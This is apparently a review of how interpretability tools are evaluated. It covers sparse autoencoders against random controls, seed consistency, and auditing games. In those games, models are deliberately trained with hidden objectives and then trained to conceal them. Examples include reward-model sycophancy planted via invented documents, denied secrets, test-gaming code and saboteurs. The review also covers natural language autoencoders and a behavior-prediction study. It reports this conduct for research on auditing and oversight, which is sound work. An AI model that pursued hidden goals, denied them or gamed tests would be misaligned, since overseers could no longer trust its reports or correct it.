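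These replies are a reasonable defense of SAEs but not of the label score, which is supposed to save people from examining thousands of latents. Heap and colleagues now make much the same distinction. They claim that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

The size of the problem also varies between studies. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs on two trained models had label scores of 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 for randomly initialized layers.

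### Synthetic features that most SAEs missed

Korznikov and colleagues began their 2026 study by using synthetic data to test whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

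In the easier version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. A researcher who looked only at explained variance would have had no reason to prefer TopK.

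The failure may partly reflect how the team trained the SAEs. When they ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench with the same settings, TopK again did best, and Matryoshka recovered the features worst. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created that benchmark, had found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered its features best. Although the two studies measured recovery differently, Matryoshka's performance probably depends a lot on its training settings. The experiment is therefore better evidence against explained variance than against those three designs.

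### Freezing part of the SAE

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part had to stay at, or close to, its random starting values:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every latent's direction is random and fixed. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, still learns.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
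- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random and fixed. The threshold for firing and the decoder still learn.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. These results are for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training seeds. "Causal editing" is the RAVEL score from SAEBench.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
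|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A frozen version of the SAE had a label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Some latents in the partly random SAEs even had abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

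Korznikov and colleagues say that the frozen versions match trained SAEs on label score (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single frozen version did that well on everything. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which was poor at editing. The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was weak at probing with five latents (0.72 against 0.85).

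Label scores and sparse probing depend only on the SAE's encoder, as Chanin's test with shuffled decoder directions showed. The frozen-decoder SAE's good probing score is therefore weak evidence that learning doesn't matter, because its encoder can still learn. The frozen-encoder SAE is the more relevant control for these tests, and it did worse. In probing with one latent, it kept about 62 percent of the trained SAE's lead over guessing, and only about 30 percent of its latents had label scores above 0.7.

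The decoder matters for causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving all the others. The SAE with a frozen decoder beat that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did.

The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained SAE at editing, but it can learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

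d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. If u points along a real feature, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically manage only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of pointing within 0.8 of a given feature's direction by luck, but a latent doesn't have to be that close to be useful.

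Under stricter limits, editing scores were 0.71 with a minimum similarity of 0.9 and 0.68 with 0.95, compared with 0.56 when the same kind of random directions were frozen. So most of the improvement came from a small amount of learning. This fits the team's suggestion that SAEs can do well by making small adjustments to random directions, but it also suggests that the edits work because of those adjustments.

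At the other two places tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so these results are weak evidence about whether frozen SAEs can edit as well as trained ones. Across all three places, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

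The experiment still shows that a probing score of 0.72 means little by itself, because an SAE with random directions gets 0.69. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the difference in scores on each metric. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

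### Is the metric or the tool at fault?

When a trained SAE and a random one get the same score, the metric may be unable to detect what the trained one learned, or the trained one may have learned nothing useful. A second measurement is needed to distinguish these explanations. For random transformers, entropy showed a difference that label scores did not, so the problem was at least partly in the label score. In the synthetic experiment, comparison with the known features showed that three SAE designs had failed and that explained variance had not detected the failure.

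Klotz and colleagues found that CKNNA, a measure of how well two representations agree, gave an untrained SAE a higher score than trained ones.

Trained SAEs have also clearly beaten random controls on some practical tasks. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used a language model's activations to predict the results of clinical trials. Probes built on SAE latents did better on every reported measure than probes built on the same number of random directions. The random directions had no learned part, so they were an easier control to beat than a frozen SAE.

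A random control can be too weak even when it matches the trained tool on basic statistics. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and average sparsity, but 11 percent of the random dictionary's features never fired on a calibration sample, and its activity was spread less evenly over inputs. The study did set a useful precedent by fixing its decision rule in advance. If the random dictionary came within noise of the SAE on at least 8 of 16 comparisons, the results would no longer be credited to the SAE's learned features.

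### Agreement between training seeds

Another check trains SAEs on the same trained model and the same data, changing only their random starting values. If SAEs find the model's true features, two runs should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same data by pairing their latents one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42 percent were shared, and even among nine runs, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one.

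Latents without a partner had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no equivalent in another run. A single SAE therefore misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE latents are a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

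The 30 percent overlap fell with more latents and rose with longer training. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of latents matched between seeds when two latents had to be each other's nearest neighbors to count as a match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. All three studies used a similarity cutoff of 0.7.

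### Should consistency be a requirement?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test. Without that agreement, they have to label every new SAE from scratch, and others may be unable to reproduce a finding about a particular latent. The paper proposes reporting MCC, the average similarity used in SynthSAEBench, but between the latents of two SAEs instead of between latents and true features.

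TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached a consistency score of 0.80 with the training settings that gave the highest score. Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones, averaging 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. This is a concern for safety work, where the feature of interest may be rare.

Some researchers object that a decomposition can be useful without being unique, and that demanding stability too early could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration, but want evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds while treating an SAE's features as one valid approximation among several.

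Consistency can't establish correctness, because every run may make the same mistake. Feature absorption lowers an SAE's loss, so training pushes every run toward it. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, gives essentially the same directions every time, but this doesn't make them the model's features. Among the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, the standard SAE was by far the most stable, with fewer than 1 percent of its latents failing to reappear. Yet it did worse than the newer designs on most of SAEBench. (Song and colleagues found standard SAEs less consistent than TopK, partly because many of their latents rarely fired.)

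SAEs can also be nearly correct and still differ between training runs. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. Their similarity to the true features was 0.95, but their similarity to one another was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, different runs had learned different, equally good matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues found another reason for disagreement. Latents that rarely reappeared still lay in roughly the same region of activation space in each run. If several features share a plane, many pairs of directions describe that plane equally well, and each run may produce a different pair. In a synthetic test, features confined to a plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time, while the others nearly always did. In GPT-2, removing unstable latents did far less damage to reconstruction and prediction than removing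 stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

Two sparse autoencoder latents can match in direction but have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether matched latents in image models had the same effect when ablated. In three settings with 512 pairs each, 54, 230 and 356 pairs passed. None of 4,608 randomly rearranged pairs passed, so the matches were better than chance but often unreliable.

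Consistency across SAE training runs can distinguish a trained network from a random one, which label scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the label scores could still be high. This may be partly because the SAEs had 16,384 latents and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each run could learn detectors for a different set of tokens. Those detectors would accurately describe the random network even though they didn't reappear in other runs.

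## From March 2025: helping an auditor find a planted behavior

A researcher who trains a probe already knows which concept to look for, but an auditor often doesn't and may only suspect that something is wrong with a model. To test whether interpretability tools help in this situation, researchers train a model to behave oddly in some way and usually also train it not to admit to the behavior. Investigators who know nothing about the behavior then look for it with and without a given tool, and the difference in their results is the tool's uplift.

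Researchers call this an *auditing game*. The answer key records what the model does and how its makers trained it to do that, but not the activations that produce this behavior. A tool can therefore score well despite misrepresenting the model's internals if it happens to point the investigator in the right direction, or score badly despite being accurate if the investigator can't use it.

### A model that tried to please its grader

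*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and others in March 2025, describes the game that later studies keep returning to. The target was a version of Claude with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly with a *reward model*, a model that grades another model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reuses this game and describes how the model acquired the motive. The training text included invented documents about a University of Oxford study that never took place, which supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win,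 an auditor has to find the motive behind these behaviors, not just notice the behaviors.

Three of the four human teams found the motive. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, but Marks acknowledged that semantic search of the training data also did well in this exercise. With four teams and such unequal access, the game couldn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

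The game is also hard to repeat, because people can't play again once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start over each time. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning.

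However, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win only with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents. They failed with an SAE trained on text that left those documents out. An SAE might be little more than a complicated way to search the training data for something incriminating. That could still be useful to a developer who has all the data, but it is a much weaker achievement than reading a motive from the model's activations.

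Anthropic also developed its agents on this game, which may have inflated their win rates. The agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool may help an agent more or less than it helps a human auditor.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task. They trained three kinds of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one answered as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of a tool.

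They compared two groups of tools. *White-box* tools use the model's internals. Besides SAEs, these included the *logit lens*, which converts a middle-layer activation into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. *Black-box* tools use only the model's input and output text. The most successful of these was *prefilling*, which supplies the opening words of the model's reply for it to continue.

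When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with two of the three kinds of models. The logit lens and SAEs also helped with those two, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. Almost nothing worked on the third kind, which had a secret word.

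With ordinary prompts, white-box tools usually helped the auditor significantly more than reading the conversation alone. As a control, the team gave the auditor the same kind of output from the original model, which had never learned the secret. This didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the useful information came from the model that had learned the secret. Lists of words helped more than written descriptions of SAE latents, which were often too broad for such specific secrets.

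### AuditBench

A tool might do well on one planted behavior for reasons that don't apply to others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 targets from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviors. The behaviors include flattery, invented citations, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and skepticism about AI regulation. The team planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations that showed it or on documents that described it, and combined each way with two methods of training the model to conceal the behavior.

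The models needed concealment training because many of them otherwise confessed to their planted behavior. In a blog post about the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts before concealment training, and on about 2 percent after the more effective version of it.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it named up to ten possible behaviors, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each target, which comes to 896 runs per configuration. These are some of the success rates:

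| Tool, in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant. In the "user's messages" method, the target writes what the user might say next. The helper is another language model that produces many varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. None of the three methods improved on chat when the agent had to think of the inputs itself.

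White-box tools helped the agent on some kinds of targets. The five tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two forms of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the rate hardly changed. On models given the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

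SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one model whose planted behavior was skepticism of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion with a helper.

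Text completion, the most successful tool at 58 percent overall, did much better on some targets than on others. It found the behavior in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents, which implies only about 31 percent on models trained on conversations. A model that has learned from thousands of documents about its own behavior will readily write more of them, so text completion benefited from the way the behavior was planted. It might do much worse on a fault that arose in another way. On the hardest targets, which combined training on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

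Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, since an auditor can make nine false accusations without penalty. False accusations would be a serious problem in a real audit. Partly for this reason, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a blind game. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

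### When good evidence doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an agent, by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three causes.

**Agents didn't use the tools enough.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

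**Noisy tools distracted agents.** Steering a target toward honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat-only agents, but they found a behavior about animal welfare less often, in 37 runs rather than 60.

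**Agents couldn't turn evidence into the right hypothesis.** One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. One of its SAE latents was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

The gap is a serious problem for methods that judge a tool by its output alone, such as automated label scores. It also makes uplift harder to interpret, because low uplift may reflect the quality of the tool, the way researchers presented its output, or the skill of the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the SAE and oracle outputs heavily before an agent could use them, and they expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their ranking is therefore good evidence about what helps Claude Haiku 4.5, but weaker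 evidence about what would help a stronger investigator.

### Tools that answer in words

An activation oracle gives the auditor an answer in ordinary language, whereas an SAE leaves thousands of latents to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on several kinds of tasks, including answering questions about activations and predicting the text around an activation. In one demonstration, the target model was playing a game in which it hinted at the word "tree" without ever writing it. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word from the target's activations.

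An oracle's correct answers are hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. Its answer would be correct but would not describe the target's internal processing. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by around 10 percent in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes invented explanations with great confidence.

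*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which the same team introduced in May 2026, need no questions. An NLA consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the target. One, V, reads an activation x and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, R, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

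This is the reconstruction term of an SAE with a written text in place of the latents. It doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, because without this some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They also added a penalty to keep the writing from drifting too far. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance, compared with 30 to 40 percent after training on the summaries alone.

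As reconstruction improved, the explanations became more useful for recovering facts that the team could check, such as a user's occupation. But the rate of false statements about the text remained substantial and roughly constant. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several tokens. Deleting a true statement usually damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be of much use for checking single statements.

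Readers can easily catch errors about the text, but when an explanation suggests that Claude suspects it is being tested, they have nothing to check it against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims by changing things that should affect the suspicion. NLAs indicated suspicion more often on test prompts than in ordinary use, more often after steering toward it, and generally less often after the team made the prompts more realistic. These results support using the NLA as a relative measure, but they don't show that Claude suspects a test 20 percent of the time when the NLA indicates suspicion 20 percent of the time.

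### Could NLAs find the hidden motive?

The team then tried NLAs on the game from 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that auditors with an NLA and no access to the target's training data found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

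In a typical successful audit, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and read in the output that this was an instance of known reward-model biases. SAE latents had shown the chocolate but not why the target added it. SAEs didn't reliably help the agent in any configuration.

A gain of about ten points is impressive on a task where other tools achieved almost nothing, though the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. These agents also did better than those with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

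Three features of the experiment probably helped the NLA. First, its two models started as copies of the target, so their weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. The explanation could have come partly from that knowledge instead of the activation. Feeding the NLA activations from the original Claude, as Cywiński and colleagues did with their tools, would help show how much came from each. Second, the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer included individual biases but never the motive, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. Third, the researchers found that their grading rules gave too little credit for evidence from internals, so they increased it. They finalized the new rules before grading all the runs.

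The result is still evidence that NLAs can help an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that their explanations accurately describe activations. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it reads the results cautiously.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The most important objection to all these games is that a planted behavior may be much easier to find than a natural one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on a single subject, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference over the first few tokens:

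δ = average of (x after fine-tuning − x before)

Although the text had nothing to do with baking, the subject of the fine-tuning was clear when the team turned δ into words or added it to the model's activations. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one steered model began a text on how to bake a cake.

An AI agent with this information, allowed five exchanges with the models, identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of them. An agent that could only chat did so for 39 percent with fifty exchanges. With no exchanges, the information from δ was enough for 82 percent. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

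Minder and colleagues suggest that the models overfit. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by representing cake all the time. When the team removed δ's direction, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text during fine-tuning greatly reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the models also tended to learn the false facts less well, an effect that was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B.

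This problem had already distorted at least one result. Cywiński and colleagues explain in a footnote that, for an earlier draft of their paper, they trained two of their three kinds of models without mixing in unrelated conversations. White-box tools were "unrealistically effective" at finding the secret word in those models. For the final version, they used ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data, and the tools became largely ineffective on direct questions about the word.

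Sheshadri and colleagues accept that the models in AuditBench are narrow fine-tunes and may be unusually easy to audit. If that helped white-box tools, it is even more discouraging that black-box tools still did better. But text completion also had an advantage on models trained on documents, so the comparison doesn't predict which kind of tool would do better on a natural fault.

### The same behavior, planted in different ways

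Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behavior.) They used three harmless behaviors: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each behavior by seven methods in small models of about a billion parameters, making 61 models in all. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the behavior about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one version simply because that version's behavior was stronger.

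Results from activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it all varied widely with the training method. In most cases, the gap between the easiest and hardest versions of the same behavior was substantial. The order of difficulty changed with the behavior, the tool and the model. SAEs produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

One of the seven methods was meant to be more realistic. The researchers altered part of the data from the model's original preference training instead of adding a behavior to a finished model. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than the others, and models that learned a behavior by imitating another model's answers were harder still. A tool's score on one set of planted behaviors is therefore a poor guide to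 its score on another, even when the behaviors look the same from outside.

AuditBench's four training combinations partly address this. Nobody knows which of them, if any, produces models that resemble a future model with a real fault, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of targets. This can expose a tool that works on only one kind, but it can't help if all the planted behaviors differ from natural ones in the same way.

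Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, proposed checking test models before using them to judge tools. A good test model should show the planted behavior, keep the original's general knowledge and conversational ability, and have reasoning and activations that look normal. Many published models fail these checks. In one collection, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, the models scored only 46.7 percent of the original's level for natural reasoning.

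To repair such damage, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

The planted behavior is at full strength when q = 1 and gone when q = 0. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps the behavior and undoes most of the damage. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend preference training over imitation of examples, because it changes the model less. Contrary to the advice of Minder and colleagues, they warn against routinely mixing in chat data, which lowered conversational quality in some of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Duplicates may explain part of that harm, since they later found many in one of their chat datasets.

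Minder and colleagues showed that careless training can make a behavior too easy to read, but it can apparently also make one too hard to read. Among 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behavior in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. So we can't discount scores on existing games by assuming that the games always overstate how well interpretability tools work. However, the correlation comes from a small set of models and doesn't show that losing knowledge made the behavior harder to read.

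These checks also assume that a realistic faulty model would closely resemble the model it came from. That is reasonable for a fault added at the end of training, but less so for one that developed gradually throughout training. Nobody has a complete answer key for a gradual fault, which is one reason researchers have begun to try the same tools on behaviors that nobody planted.

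## August 2026: predicting ordinary model behavior

To test an explanation of behavior that nobody deliberately built into a model, researchers can change the prompt and check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" The main score counts how often such expectations are right:

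precision = (changed inputs where the reader's guess matches the model's answer) / (changed inputs where the explanation supports a guess)

A true and sensible explanation can score poorly on this measure. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, although its explanation implies "yes". On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 percent. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

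The test needs no access to the model's internals because it compares predictions with the model's own output on the changed input. It works for any kind of explanation, whether the model wrote it or a tool produced it from activations. However, it measures how useful an explanation is to a reader, not whether it is true. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it does, but nobody can predict an answer by reading them. The score also depends on which changed inputs the researchers choose.

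A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret on its own, since a reader might have guessed just as well without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess once without the explanation and once with it. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure how much interpretability tools help.

### How CHIVE finds causes

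Most earlier studies planted a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and checked whether removing it changed the answer. The cause is then easy to establish, but every case is much the same. Karvonen and colleagues wanted varied behaviors that nobody had planted, so they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

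1. **Sample.** Run the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how often the behavior now occurs. It does this about 10 to 15 times, testing rival explanations as well as its favorite.
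4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weak investigations are dropped.

One investigation produced the randomNum example, in which Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called max and min. The agent's edits show how it narrowed down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
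| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| Only max gets a neutral name | 17% |
| Only min gets a neutral name | 7% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
| The rest of the program is removed | 93% |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

A pair of names that suggest a lower and an upper limit seems to mislead Gemma, and the surrounding code has little effect.

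Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results, not the agent's written explanations, as the answer key. They turn the results into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims where the change falls in between, because a rate based on 30 responses can easily be off by 10 points.

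By this rule, the claim about renaming both parameters is true, because renaming them changed the rate by 83 points. Claims about removing the other code or adding the comment would be false. The request for bugs changed the rate by about 43 points, so it would give no usable claim. False claims aren't easy to dismiss, since each comes from an idea the agent chose to test.

The team also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that a second attempt didn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

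### Three tools and no uplift

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The team chose these tools because all three had helped auditors find planted behaviors. These are the AUC scores for claims about Gemma, with three different language models as the predictor:

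| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, including when it reasoned in writing before answering.

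Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to get a better result, but none produced any uplift. When they varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call, Opus's score differed from its transcript-only score by between −0.012 and +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's output on every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong ones. Finally, they restored all the claims they had filtered out.

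The four people who ran the test had little reason to want this result, because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three had helped develop NLAs.

### The missing link between cause and behavior

The predictor did pay attention to the interpretability tools. On the randomNum example, the NLA's output included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names caused the behavior. In another case, a Gemma model looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel. The model had copied a default value from the description of an unrelated tool. With the transcript alone, the predictor had leaned toward the right answer. But the NLA's output was about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

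To find out what was generally going wrong, the team examined the NLA's output on 479 true claims. The output almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior, but it stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6 percent). When the team looked at every token instead of the ones the predictor had chosen, the figure was still only 1.2 percent.

Weaker clues were more common. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found some support for the claimed cause for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Nearly all of this information was already available from the transcript, since adding the clues to the predictor's transcript-only answers raised the AUC by only 0.001.

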